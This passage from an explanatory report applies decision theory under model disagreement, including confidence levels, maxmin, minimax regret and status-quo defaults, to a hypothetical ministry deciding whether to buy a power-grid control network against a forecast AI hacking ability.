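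The ministry should then compare the models' errors on settled questions. Its main question won't have an answer for two years, so it also needs questions that will be settled sooner, such as whether an AI system will break into a simplified copy of the network within six months. If it asks ten such questions every half-year, it will have 40 results after two years. If the measured correlation between two models' errors were then 0.5, its 95% interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.7. For ten models, correlations in that range give an effective number between about 1.4 and 3.6. The uncertainty is greater if one surprise about AI progress settled many of the questions at once.

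Correlation also misses the simplest shared error, a constant bias, because it measures only whether two models' errors rise and fall together around their own averages. If every model is about 15 points too low on every question, with small unrelated variations, the correlation between their errors is close to zero. The ministry should also check whether the models' average errors have the same sign.

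Some flaws won't show up in past errors, so the ministry needs critics to look for them. It can ask each critic for one fact that, if true, would make every model in the ensemble wrong, and for a way to check it. Sarma and colleagues suggest bringing econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology into forecasting, and these people are less likely to share the modellers' habits. The ministry should ask for facts that would make the forecasts too early and for facts that would make them too late. One critic might suggest that AI systems fail as soon as a live defender changes the network, which the ministry could test with a small exercise. Another might suggest that a developer already has a suitable AI system and hasn't announced it. No published trend would reveal this, but a regulator with access to the laboratory could find out.

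### Allowing for the errors that remain

A simple way to allow for shared errors is to give each group of related models one vote, based on its median forecast. Grouping the models by data gives two yes votes out of five, which falls short of the 60% threshold. The METR group and the computing-power model count as yes, while the other benchmarks, the attack records and the judgment group count as no. Grouping the models by method puts the capability index with the METR trend lines, in a group with a median of 34%, and puts the simulations in their own group. Three of the five groups then count as yes, which meets the threshold, so the order goes through.

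Neither grouping is obviously correct. The hurricane ensemble in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* has the same difficulty. Twelve of its 13 models come from combining two ways of estimating landfalls, the inclusion or omission of temperatures in the Indian and Pacific oceans, and three treatments of the Atlantic cycle. An insurer could divide them into two groups of six or three groups of four, depending on which of these choices it groups them by. Group voting also discards information, because a carefully built new model in a crowded group may have no effect. The ministry should fix the groups before it sees the forecasts, because the choice of groups can decide the result.

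It can also reserve some probability for the chance that no model in the ensemble describes what will happen. If the reserve is *u*, a model's forecast is *p*, and the ministry would assign probability *b* to the ability if all its models failed, the adjusted forecast is

(1 − *u*) × *p* + *u* × *b*.

With a reserve of 20%, the result depends heavily on *b*. If *b* is 50%, the capability index rises to 22.8% and the platform to 21.2%, so eight models support the order. If *b* is zero, the oldest trend line falls to 19.2% and only five models support it. The reserve makes the ministry allow for the possibility that all its models fail, but the ministry then has to choose *b* for that case without a model to rely on.

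A ministry that can't choose *b* could add empty seats to the count. With ten models and two empty seats, the 60% threshold requires eight yes votes instead of six. This is easy to administer, but it can only make the measure harder to adopt, so it is a poor response to a shared error that makes every forecast date too late.

Another option is to widen the ensemble's range. Suppose all ten models had given forecasts between 25% and 35%. Doubling the width of that range gives 20% to 40%, and anything wider includes probabilities at which the ministry would not order. The choice of factor can therefore determine whether the ministry orders. Very wide ranges are also not useful, because they contain the break-even probability whatever the models forecast. Widening a range equally at both ends makes little sense if the suspected error is in one direction.

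The IPCC has lowered the probability it attaches to a range without changing the range. In its Fifth Assessment Report (2013), it used the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of its climate models' projections of global temperature. For the highest emissions scenario, this gave warming of 2.6 to 4.8°C by the late 21st century, compared with 1986–2005. A range covering 90% of the model results would normally be labelled "very likely", meaning a probability of at least 90%. The IPCC called this one only "likely", meaning at least 66%, to account for additional uncertainties and different levels of confidence in the models.

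The downgrade raises the probability allowed outside the range from 10% to as much as 34%. For a bell-shaped distribution, treating a 90% range as a 66% range makes the standard deviation 1.7 times as large. But the downgrade doesn't determine how much of the outside probability lies at each end. Suppose the capability models' 5–95% range for the ability's arrival is 24 to 70 months. Taken literally, this gives a 5% chance of arrival within 24 months, and the ministry wouldn't order. After the downgrade, the chance could be as high as 17% if the outside probability splits evenly, which is still too low for the ministry to order. If two-thirds of it lies at the early end, the chance could be about 23%, which is high enough.

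The IPCC has since adopted a better method for global temperature. Its Sixth Assessment Report combined the simulations with observed warming and separate evidence on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, and gave "very likely" ranges again. Capability forecasters have no comparable record to combine with their models, so the cruder downgrade suits them better for now.

The ministry could instead keep a forecast of 30% and mark it "low confidence". The IPCC grades the quality of its evidence separately from probability in this way, and in 2013 it gave its mid-century temperature ranges only medium confidence. Adding a confidence grade avoids inventing a new number, but it affects the order only if the policy specifies how much confidence the order requires.

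None of these allowances measures undiscovered errors. The ministry has to choose the groups, the reserve, the widening factor or the grade, and it can learn only from shared errors that somebody has already noticed. A ministry that set its reserve in January 2026 would not have known about METR's faulty penalty, which METR fixed in March.

It makes sense to use group votes for overlaps listed in the register and a modest reserve for flaws that may be missing from it. Adding every other allowance would count the same doubt more than once. Even two empty seats can be too many. With five groups, the first raises the requirement from three yes votes to four and the second raises it to all five, so a single dissenting group could block the order.

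## Setting the confidence required by what is at stake

To use confidence grades, the ministry needs a way to decide how much confidence its order requires. Decision theorists have developed one called the confidence approach, in which the required confidence rises with the stakes. A forecast that is good enough for a cheap measure may therefore not be good enough for an expensive one.

### Why the stakes might matter

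The decision theorist Brian Hill, who developed the approach, imagines in *Confidence and decision* (2013) a regional governor who must decide whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage the district's maize. Meteorologists disagree about the chance of the fumes reaching the fields, but the governor thinks "at most 1 in 100,000" fairly summarizes their views, and he approves the factory. The project then falls through, and someone proposes growing genetically modified maize on the same land. Its pollen is exactly as likely to reach the fields as the fumes were, but the governor judges both the benefits and the possible harm to be a thousand times larger. Under standard decision theory, he should approve again, because multiplying everything by a thousand doesn't change which option is better. But he hesitates because he isn't sure enough of the 1 in 100,000 figure.

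Hill restates the problem as a bet. An urn holds a million red and blue balls. The governor knows that at least 990,000 are blue and at least one is red, and his advisers estimate that no more than ten are red. A small bet pays $10,000 if he draws blue and costs him $1 million if he draws red. If he trusts his advisers, the bet is worth at least $9,989.90 on average, so he takes it. A large bet multiplies both amounts by a thousand. With a billion dollars at risk, he relies only on what he knows for certain, that up to 1% of the balls may be red. At 1%, the large bet loses $100,000 on average, so he refuses it.

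In Hill's account, the governor keeps the same beliefs, even though he seems to be changing them to suit the decision, which decision theory forbids. He is fairly confident in the advisers' estimate and completely confident in the 1% limit, and he requires more confidence when he has more to lose.

A common argument for using a single probability is that anyone who doesn't can be led to accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, replies that this argument assumes people buy and sell a bet at the same price, and that the price per dollar doesn't depend on the size of the bet. Suppose someone knows only that an urn of 100 balls contains at least 10 black and 20 white ones. They might pay no more than $100,000 for a bet that pays $1 million on black, and refuse to sell the same bet for less than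 $800,000. If the bet paid only $1, they might pay much more than ten cents for it. Hill sees nothing irrational in this, and shows that people who use the confidence approach need not be vulnerable to Dutch books.

The governor who refused the large bet could still end up taking it if someone offered it to him as a thousand small bets on the same draw. The ministry could likewise avoid a strict confidence requirement by splitting its 200 million network into 20 contracts of 10 million. A policy based on stakes therefore has to assess a programme as a whole.

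### From nested sets to a decision

The approach starts with claims about a probability. Suppose the ministry accepts that the chance of the ability arriving within 24 months is about 15%, between 10% and 25%, and between 5% and 50%. These claims are nested, since each range contains the one before. The ministry can't reasonably be more confident in a narrower range than in a wider one, because the wider claim is true whenever the narrower one is.

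Hill compares nested sets to a scientific community, with the leading scientists at the centre, all full professors in a wider circle and all active researchers in the widest. The community holds a claim with limited confidence if only the leading scientists are unanimous about it, and with high confidence if every member agrees.

The philosopher Richard Bradley built the sets slightly differently in his 2017 book *Decision Theory with a Human Face*. According to Roussos's *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty* (2020), Bradley divides the possible probabilities into separate ranges, ranks them by confidence and combines them in that order. If the ministry has most confidence in 10–25% and next most in 25–50%, its lowest level is 10–25% and the level above is 10–50%.

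The ministry then groups its ranges into a few confidence levels, such as Low, Medium and High. It treats all the ranges within a level as equally well supported, so it uses the narrowest, which is the most informative.

The ministry also rates the stakes of the decision, for example on a scale from 0 to 1. A cautiousness function, *D*, assigns a confidence level to each value of the stakes. The function never assigns a lower level to higher stakes, and a more cautious ministry requires High confidence over more of the scale. The nested sets represent the ministry's beliefs about the facts, and the cautiousness function represents its attitude to acting on uncertain beliefs.

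These steps produce a range of probabilities, and the ministry still needs a rule for choosing with a range. Hill's main example is maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989. For each option, the decision maker works out the expected result at every probability in the range and notes the worst one:

value of an option = lowest expected utility over the probabilities in *D*(stakes).

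The decision maker then picks the option with the highest value. If the ministry doesn't order the network, its expected loss is 1 billion times the probability of the ability. If it orders the network, it pays 200 million either way.

| Confidence required | Range | Worst expected loss without the order | Cost of the order | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15% | 150 million | 200 million | Don't order |
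| Medium | 10–25% | 250 million | 200 million | Order |
| High | 5–50% | 500 million | 200 million | Order |

Hill also considers a unanimity rule, which ranks one option above another only if its expected result is better at every probability in the range. At Low confidence, the ministry would not order. At Medium and High, the 20% break-even point lies inside the range, so neither option is better throughout. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill 2016) treats the decision maker's preference as indeterminate in such cases, so the ministry would need a default.

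A ministry that decides to "demand more confidence when more is at stake" has not yet decided whether high stakes should make the order easier or harder to issue, because that depends on the decision rule. Under maxmin, requiring more confidence makes the ministry more willing to buy protection, because a wider range includes more alarming probabilities. Under an agreement threshold, requiring more agreement makes it less willing. A threshold of 100% works like the unanimity rule applied to the whole ensemble, with not ordering as the default.

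The choice under maxmin also depends on whether the ministry counts total losses, as the table does, or the net gain from ordering compared with doing nothing. At a probability of 10%, ordering has an expected net loss of 100 million. If the ministry counted net gains, it would now reject the order under maxmin at Medium confidence, even with the same costs and probabilities. Total losses are the better basis, because net gains leave out the damage to the grid if the ministry does nothing.

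### A hurricane contract

*Making confident decisions with model ensembles* applies these steps to an invented insurance contract. The paper's insurer would pay $100,000 if a hurricane struck Fort Lauderdale, in Florida, in 2021, and nothing otherwise. The price must cover the expected payout and a 5% return on the $100,000 that the insurer has to hold in reserve. With *p* as the probability of the hurricane, the minimum price in dollars is

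5,000 + 100,000 × *p*.

Ten models give probabilities from 0.0061 to 0.0092. The insurer scores them against past data, and the best model, which gives a probability of 0.0070, gets a weight of 23.7%. The worst gets 1.6%. The weighted average is 0.0072, which makes the minimum price $5,720. If the insurer doubled the average for safety, the price would be $6,440.

To use the confidence approach, the insurer starts with the best model and adds the others in order of their scores.

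| Models included | Range of probabilities | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| Best one | 0.0070 | Low |
| Best four | 0.0068–0.0074 | Low |
| Best five | 0.0068–0.0076 | Medium |
| Best eight | 0.0061–0.0086 | Medium |
| Best nine | 0.0061–0.0091 | High |
| All ten | 0.0061–0.0092 | High |

The insurer first planned to start the High level at eight models. But the eighth was for a different region, and the modellers doubted its results for Florida. The insurer decided that adding it shouldn't raise the confidence level, so High starts at nine.

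The insurer sets the stakes at 0.75 because this contract is its only business and could ruin it, but no lives or other businesses depend on the outcome. Its cautiousness function requires Low confidence for stakes below 0.6, Medium from 0.6 to 0.9 and High above that. The insurer needs Medium confidence, so it uses the narrowest range at that level, 0.0068 to 0.0076. A higher probability is worse for an insurer, so maxmin uses 0.0076, which gives a minimum price of $5,760.

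The same method gives the prices for the other two levels.

| Method | Probability used | Minimum price |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.0070 | $5,700 |
| Weighted average | 0.0072 | $5,720 |
| Medium confidence | 0.0076 | $5,760 |
| High confidence | 0.0091 | $5,910 |
| Doubled average | 0.0144 | $6,440 |

The insurer now bases the size of its safety margin on how far the models disagree and how much it has at risk. A colleague who used the same cautiousness function would arrive at the same price. Doubling the models' average forecast gives a probability more than 50% above the highest forecast.

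The confidence price is only 0.7% above the averaging price, largely because most of each price is the $5,000 return on the reserve. If the insurer sold 20 such contracts and spread the cost of one $100,000 reserve among them, the minimum prices would be $970 by averaging, $1,010 by confidence and $1,690 by doubling. The confidence price would then be 4% above the averaging price and 40% below the doubling price.

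The second version isn't realistic either. If all 20 contracts covered the same hurricane and it triggered the payouts, the insurer would owe $2 million but hold only $100,000. Even if they covered unrelated hurricanes, each with a probability of 0.0076, the chance of two or more payouts in a year would be about 1%, twice what the British once-in-200-years rule allows.

Roussos concludes that inflating the average by rule of thumb is baseless and not cost-effective. The example supports the complaint that the factor is arbitrary, but it can't show that doubling the average makes the price too high, because its probabilities are invented and it assumes that the ten models cover all the major scientific views. If the models shared an error and the true probability were 0.012, the insurer would need to charge at least $6,200, which is $440 more than the confidence price. A narrow range of forecasts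 leads to a small safety margin even if the models share a mistake.

When Roussos presented the example, some people objected that the 0.0076 comes from the fifth-best model, so the insurer seems to rely on a worse model when it has a better one. He replies that using maxmin to choose an action, here a price, does not mean endorsing the model at the edge of the range. If the stakes required only Low confidence, the insurer would set the price using the best model alone.

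Another objection is that a weighted average may have a better record than any single model. The paper replies that this record is unreliable when data are scarce and experts disagree about how to score it. An insurer can still centre its nested sets on the average, and the wider ranges it uses at higher stakes give some protection if the average is wrong.

### Building the nested sets

The insurer could build its ranges easily because it trusted its scores. For other cases, *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* gives a decision tree whose first question is whether the decision maker can identify a best model.

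| What the decision maker can trust | How to build the nested sets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A best model and a ranking of the others | Add the others in order of rank | The ranking depends on the data and the scoring rule |
| A best model but no ranking | Add the others in order of how close their results are to the best model's | A poor model can give a close result |
| No best model, but a statistical method | Start from the average and widen to the central 50%, 80% and so on of a bell curve | It treats the models as equally good and independent |
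| None of these | Use the full range of results, at Low confidence | The ensemble can't support a higher level |

If two scoring rules pick different best models, the decision maker can start with a range that covers both models' forecasts. The real hurricane ensemble probably belongs in the second row at best, because there are too few storms to rank the models reliably.

The paper doesn't discuss AI, but its conditions make it fairly clear where capability models belong. The first two rows don't apply because the ministry can't identify a best model for its question. Forecasters have few settled results, and success at predicting test scores may not carry over to a defended network.

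The paper recommends using a statistical centre for a small, fixed set of models that nobody can rank and whose results are all plausible. Many climate scientists think global climate models meet these conditions. A capability ensemble isn't fixed, since anyone can easily add another trend line. The ministry's ten forecasts range from 8% to 64% and average 30%. Adding three trend lines at 60% would raise the average to 37%, even if they used the same METR tasks as the existing ones.

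The bell curve also fits badly. The ten forecasts have a standard deviation of 19 points, so the central 50% of the curve runs from 18% to 43%, and the central 95% runs from −7% to 68%. The ministry could avoid negative probabilities by using the actual forecasts instead, adding them in order of distance from a centre, but it would still have to choose the centre. If it starts from the average, the first four forecasts are all above 20% and the fifth is not. If it starts from the median, the third forecast is already below 20%.

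The ministry's main question falls in the last row of the table, so the ministry can treat 8% to 64% as a range of real possibilities, but only with Low confidence. It could eventually rank its models on short-term questions that are settled often, such as next year's scores on a particular benchmark, and use a higher row for those questions.

Some climate researchers take a similar view of their own models. In 2007, David Stainforth and colleagues argued that an ensemble of climate models gives only a set of outcomes that planners can't dismiss, and that further research would probably widen the set. *Making confident decisions* calls this view extreme. If most scientists accepted it, nobody would regard the IPCC's assessments as useful for decisions. The view is less extreme when applied to capability models, because they don't have decades of observations behind them.

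The last row also offers an alternative to the IPCC's practice of calling a range "likely" when the models alone would make it "very likely". The paper suggests stating both instead, with "very likely" at medium confidence and "likely" at high confidence. Readers could then see how much of the downgrade comes from doubts about the models. The ministry could similarly publish 8–64% at Low confidence and a wider range, based on its experts' judgment, at Medium.

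### When high stakes widen the range too far

If the order requires High confidence and the ensemble supports only Low, the ministry has to use a wider range than any of its models gives. In the extreme case, the range is 0% to 100%, which is always correct but uninformative.

Under the unanimity rule, the ministry could then never decide to order the network, whatever its models forecast. Under maxmin, it would always order at any price up to 1 billion, even if all ten models put the probability below 1%, because the worst expected loss from not ordering is the full 1 billion.

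With less extreme ranges, evidence can have some effect on the decision. Under maxmin, the top of the range sets the most the ministry would pay, which is 640 million if the range is 8–64% and 850 million if doubts about the models widen it to 2–85%. At a price of 200 million, the ministry orders in both cases. It would decline only if the top of the range fell below 20%, and that would take strong evidence.

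Hill and his colleagues have answered the charge of excessive caution, though mostly for small decisions. In *Environmental Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, a plain-language account of the hurricane work, Roussos, Bradley and Frigg note that someone who hears forecasts of 30%, 50% and 80% for rain and always takes every view into account may carry an umbrella every day. Hill points out that ordinary maxmin uses the same range of probabilities for a $1 bet as for a $1 billion bet. The confidence approach lets a person use a narrow range for the $1 bet and a wide one for the $1 billion bet.

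That helps with umbrellas, but not with decisions that combine high stakes and poor evidence, as many in AI security do. For these, Roussos accepts that a decision maker who requires High confidence will need a wider range than the models support. He also notes, more generally, that people who aren't completely averse to uncertainty can still use maxmin if their cautiousness function requires only moderate confidence over most of the scale. A ministry with such a function could use a narrower range for the network, but it would be relying on weaker evidence for an important decision and should at least say so publicly.

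Collecting evidence is a better remedy where there is time for it. In Bradley's account, the required confidence stays fixed while evidence narrows the range that meets it. Roussos illustrates this with an urn that contains an unknown mix of black and red balls. After ten draws, seven of them black, a standard 95% interval for the share of black balls runs from about 40% to 89%. After 100 draws, 55 of them black, it runs from about 45% to 64%. The ministry can't sample future outcomes this way, but it could test AI systems on a simplified copy of its network. If its range fell to 5–15%, it should not order under either rule.

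### Smooth ambiguity

Another family of theories avoids the sudden widening by giving some weight to every probability. In the smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, the decision maker gives each model a weight *w*ᵢ and works out the expected utility EUᵢ of an option under each one. The value of the option is

*w*₁φ(EU₁) + *w*₂φ(EU₂) + … ,

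where φ is a curve. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary averaging. If it bends so that bad expectations count more than proportionally, the decision maker dislikes disagreement among the models.

Two equally weighted models might give 2% and 34%, which correspond to expected losses of 20 million and 340 million from not ordering the network. The average loss is 180 million, less than the network's 200 million cost, so a ministry that averaged the forecasts would not order. If φ penalises the square of each expected loss, the ministry instead uses the square root of the average squared loss, which is 241 million, and orders. If both models had given 18%, that figure would have been 180 million and the ministry would not have ordered. Maxmin over both models would use the 340 million loss and ignore the 2% forecast.

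Hill objects that the smooth model can't reproduce the governor's choices if the governor ignores his advisers whenever he could lose more than $10 million. This matters only to someone who already finds those choices reasonable. Hill's practical objection is stronger. The smooth model needs an exact curve and a numerical weight for every forecasting model, and the ministry has no reliable way to set those weights. The confidence approach needs only a ranking of probabilities by confidence and a required level of confidence for each value of the stakes.

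One advantage of the smooth model is that a small change in the inputs has a small effect on the value of each option. In the hurricane example, raising the stakes from 0.89 to 0.91 moves the insurer from Medium to High confidence and raises its price from $5,760 to $5,910. In the ministry's illustration, moving from Low to Medium confidence reverses the decision, so officials who want a particular outcome have good reason to argue about the stakes.

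### Comparing levels across decisions

The ministry can apply one cautiousness function to both AI and flood forecasts only if "high" confidence means the same thing in each. A set of nested ranges doesn't guarantee this, because it shows only which ranges have better support than others for the same question. Even the best-supported range may have very little evidence behind it.

Roussos argues that Hill and Bradley didn't give this enough attention in their formal work. He explains that if he would be shot for losing a bet, he would want to be very confident in his estimate of the odds, not just more confident in it than in the alternatives. He proposes tying each confidence level to a standard of evidence that stays the same across decisions, so that different officials could agree on whether a claim qualifies. He suggests using the methods scientists already have for grading evidence.

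For example, the ministry might require at least 40 settled forecasts and two unrelated sources of data for Medium confidence. A flood model with decades of river records could easily meet that standard, but a capability model probably couldn't, so forecasts about AI would often be rated Low confidence. Relaxing the standard for them would hide the difference in evidence that the levels are meant to show.

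Roussos also reports the complaint that the approach has too many "levers", because a decision maker can express caution through both the decision rule and the cautiousness function. One ministry might combine maxmin, a very cautious rule, with a function that rarely requires High confidence, while another might combine a bolder rule with a stricter function. Roussos calls this flexibility a benefit, but says he doesn't know how to set the cautiousness function under maxmin so that it matches a given attitude to uncertainty. Two ministries with the same attitude could therefore reach different decisions.

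### Who sets the stakes and the caution

Roussos divides the work in an insurance company among several groups. The shareholders' appetite for uncertainty determines the cautiousness function, senior managers set the method for rating stakes, and the science department supplies the probabilities and nested sets. Managers and scientists must work together to group the ranges into levels, because managers can't judge the evidence alone.

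For public decisions, *Making confident decisions* suggests using public and political debate to settle how much confidence to require. A parliament could adopt the cautiousness function, the ministry could rate each decision on a published scale, and a scientific agency could build the nested sets. The comparison with a company is limited because shareholders who dislike a firm's attitude to risk can sell their shares, while people who depend on the power grid can't opt out of the ministry's. Some would also lose more than others from an attack, or from cuts to the services that the 200 million would otherwise pay for.

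How to rate the stakes is also a choice, though it can look technical. Hill rates them by the worst outcome an option could have, but presents this as only one reasonable method. Suppose that requiring AI developers to tell the ministry about relevant test results costs 1 million and would prevent 20 million of the loss if the ability arrived. With or without this requirement, the worst outcome is an attack that costs about 1 billion, so under Hill's method the cheap requirement has nearly the same stakes as the new network.

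It makes more sense to rate the stakes by the largest difference the choice could make. That is 20 million for the reporting duty and 1 billion for the network, so the ministry might require Low confidence for the duty and Medium for the network. All ten forecasts in the ministry's ensemble are above the duty's break-even probability of 5%, so the ministry would adopt the duty under either rule. The network breaks even at 20%, which is well inside the ensemble's range of 8% to 64% and would also be inside any wider range used at Medium confidence. The ministry would therefore order the network under maxmin, but the unanimity rule would not settle the choice.

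The ministry should fix its decision rule, its scale for the stakes and its cautiousness function before it sees the forecasts. Otherwise, an official who had seen them could get the network ordered by choosing maxmin, or block it by choosing the unanimity rule with no order as the default.

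## Deciding what holds when the models disagree

When too few models agree to meet the threshold, the default applies. This will happen often, because when an ensemble's forecasts range from 8% to 64%, many measures will be supported by some forecasts but not others. Choosing a default requires knowing what the measure costs, what it could prevent and whether it could cause harm itself.

### When disagreement affects the decision

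The ministry's 20% break-even probability is an example of the cost-loss rule from weather forecasting. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather forecasting system, credits the rule to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. Under the rule, a measure is worth taking when the probability *p* that the ability arrives is above *C*/*L*, where *C* is the cost of the measure and *L* is the loss it averts if the ability arrives.

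People who use the same forecast can have very different values of *C*/*L*. Extra fuel for a hospital's generators might cost 2% of what a blackout would cost the hospital. A factory might have to spend half of its possible loss on a generator. If the forecasts run from 5% to 40%, every model supports buying the fuel and no model supports buying the generator, so neither the hospital nor the factory needs to know which model is right. In general:

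- if the lowest forecast is above *C*/*L*, all the models favour acting
- if the highest forecast is below *C*/*L*, all the models favour waiting
- if *C*/*L* is between the lowest and highest forecasts, the models split.

*GenCast* therefore scores weather forecasts separately for users with different ratios. The score is zero if a forecast saves the user no more than knowing the event's usual frequency would, and one if it saves as much as a perfect forecast would. The ministry can't calculate such a score, because nobody knows the usual frequency of AI systems taking over power grids.

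### Four rules for the same split

Suppose the ministry could set up a round-the-clock security watch over its existing network. The watch would cost 10 million and avert a loss of 100 million, so it breaks even if the chance of that loss is 10%. The lowest forecast is 5% and the highest is 40%. If the ministry waits, its expected loss is 5 million under the lowest forecast and 40 million under the highest, compared with 10 million for the watch.

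Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, added a default to the unanimity rule. A person keeps the status quo unless every probability in the range favours a change. The ministry has no watch now. Under this rule it waits, because the watch loses 5 million on average if the 5% forecast is right. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of an established medical treatment as the default when judging a new treatment.

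Reversing Bewley's rule makes protection the default, so the ministry goes without a safeguard only if all the models agree that it isn't worth its cost. Here the 40% forecast supports the watch, so the ministry sets it up. Maxmin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, leads to the same choice, because the watch costs at most 10 million, while waiting costs up to 40 million.

Under minimax regret, the ministry compares each option with the best option under each forecast and picks the one with the smaller maximum regret. At 5%, the watch costs 5 million more than waiting. At 40%, waiting costs 30 million more than the watch, so the ministry picks the watch. The largest regret from acting is *C* − *p*(low) × *L*, and the largest from waiting is *p*(high) × *L* − *C*. Acting has the smaller maximum regret when *C*/*L* is below the midpoint of the forecast range.

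| Rule | Forecast compared with *C*/*L* | Decision | Most the ministry would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, with waiting as the default | Lowest, 5% | Wait | 5 million |
| Minimax regret | Midpoint, 22.5% | Act | 22.5 million |
| Maxmin | Highest, 40% | Act | 40 million |
| Unanimity, with acting as the default | Highest, 40% | Act | 40 million |

With ten models and a 60% agreement threshold, the ministry acts if the sixth-highest forecast is above *C*/*L*. One extreme model can't decide the outcome, although it can under each rule in the table. Unanimity is especially fragile. If each of ten models independently has a 90% chance of supporting a worthwhile measure, all ten will support it only 35% of the time.

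Another weakness of minimax regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose the watch costs 22 million instead of 10 million. Its largest regret is 17 million, against 18 million for waiting, so the ministry sets it up. An official then adds a third option, cutting existing security, which saves 3 million but raises the loss from an attack to 120 million. At the 5% forecast, this option has an expected cost of 3 million, which raises the watch's largest regret to 19 million. The largest regret is still 18 million for waiting, and it is 23 million for cutting security. The ministry now waits, although it has learned nothing new about AI. A policy that uses minimax regret should therefore fix the list of options along with the rule.

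Some decision theorists use unanimity when the models agree and maxmin when they don't. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020) explain why in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*. The decision maker can convince other people that a policy is better if every expert prefers it, but when the experts split, the decision maker needs only a choice that nobody can show to be wrong. The combined rule assumes, among other things, that the decision maker should take a certain option unless the experts unanimously support an uncertain one. For the ministry, the certain option is to pay 10 million for the watch. Bewley's default instead keeps things as they are, leaving the ministry with the uncertain loss.

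Bastianello and colleagues also show that the combined rule can lead to decisions that people regret as soon as they learn more. Suppose an attack is coming through suppliers, stolen passwords or software flaws. The models agree that the chance of it coming through suppliers is one-third, but they don't establish how the other two-thirds divides between passwords and software. One plan covers passwords and software, so its chance of working is two-thirds. Another covers suppliers and software, so its chance is somewhere between one-third and one. The models don't agree on which plan is better, so the ministry compares worst cases and picks the first.

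In six months, the ministry will learn whether the attack is coming through software. If it is, both plans work. If it isn't, the chance that it is coming through suppliers is at least one in three, while the chance that it is coming through passwords could be zero, so the second plan has the better worst case. Today the ministry has chosen the first plan, even though neither finding would make it prefer that plan.

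The proposed fix is to add beliefs to the set by combining one expert's probabilities for the news with another's view of what each piece of news would imply. In the example, the first plan's worst case then falls to zero, and the ministry picks the second plan from the start. But a larger set makes unanimity rarer, so the default applies more often.

### When the measure could do harm

The watch can waste money but can't cause a blackout. Suppose the ministry considers an automatic cut-off that disconnects part of the grid when it detects an intruder. It would also cost 10 million and avert 100 million of damage, but a false alarm at the wrong moment would cause 300 million of damage. Engineers' estimates of the chance of that range from 1% to 20%, so the expected cost of installing the cut-off is between 13 million and 70 million.

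| | Lowest expected cost | Highest expected cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install the cut-off | 13 million | 70 million | 65 million |
| Wait | 5 million | 40 million | 27 million |

The ministry now waits under both maxmin and minimax regret. The regret from installing the cut-off is largest if the ability has a 5% chance of arriving and the cut-off has a 20% chance of failing badly. Under the rule that keeps safeguards unless everyone agrees to go without them, the ministry still installs the cut-off, because a 40% chance that the ability arrives and a 1% chance that the cut-off fails badly would justify it. That rule looked cautious when the safeguard was harmless, but here it exposes the ministry to the worst result in the table.

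With *q* as the chance of harm and *H* as its size, the break-even probability becomes

(*C* + *q* × *H*) / *L*,

which runs from 13% to 70% for the cut-off. An ensemble that forecasts only the arrival of the ability can't settle this choice, however well its models agree.

Bastianello and colleagues describe the precautionary principle as judging a policy by the opinion of the most pessimistic expert. To apply it to the cut-off, someone has to decide whether that expert is the one who fears AI systems or the engineer who fears the device. AI policy raises similar conflicts. Sarma and colleagues list limits that cripple the defensive use of present AI tools as a danger of premature regulation. For example, a ban on AI systems that are good at hacking might take them away from the people who look for weaknesses in the grid before attackers do.

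### The case for waiting

Bewley's theory permits waiting but doesn't require it. He writes that "inertia is not a consequence of rationality" and presents it as an additional assumption that a rational person may adopt. When the models split, changing course would be just as rational. He does give a practical reason for some inertia. A person who chooses arbitrarily whenever the probabilities don't settle the matter can keep reversing their choices and lose a little money each time. The ministry might set up its watch in spring, disband it in autumn and then pay to set it up again. Keeping the status quo prevents this, but only by favouring whatever the ministry happened to do first. Two ministries with the same forecasts and costs could differ for years because one of them already had a watch.

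Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a political argument for waiting in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that they reposted in October 2026. A government that acts on a forecast has to be able to explain it to the public. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The explanation matters more when a policy imposes large and uneven burdens. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI systems openly, which would require some people and firms to give up a present benefit because of a speculative future risk.

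Narayanan and Kapoor criticise estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They say that a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic with similar past events, an accepted theory or a personal judgment. Insurers can use past car accidents, and astronomers can combine past impacts with physics to estimate the risk from asteroids. Human extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no accepted theory for estimating its probability. They do not reject forecasting in general. The repost says that putting numbers on forecasts is usually good, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel on AI.

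Their objection applies less to the ministry's question, which concerns one ability within 24 months and has a test that can settle it. Forecasters can also build a track record on similar questions that resolve sooner. Part of the objection still applies, because drawing conclusions about a defended network from test tasks depends on personal judgment, and the ministry would have to explain that inference to people who doubt it.

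The objection also matters more for measures that restrict what people may do. If the government bans the open release of some AI systems, waiting is a more natural default than it is when the ministry buys a control network, which spends public money but forbids nobody anything. The weak point in the argument is that waiting also puts people at risk. Households that depend on the grid are owed an explanation too, and they could reasonably reject a forecast of 5% as a reason to leave it exposed.

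### The case for acting

The main reason to act before the models agree is that AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks appears slowly, so governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. But if they act early, they may lock in measures that don't work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". The dilemma therefore supports acting early only where the measure is likely to work or is easy to undo.

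The time a measure takes to set up strongly affects how long a government can wait for evidence. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments can wait for observed changes in employment before they adjust labour policy, but add that unemployment insurance and retraining schemes take years of legislative and administrative work to build. A government that started only after mass job losses would leave workers unprotected while it built them. Similarly, a government can wait for much better evidence before setting up a security watch that takes a month than before setting up a network that takes 18 months.

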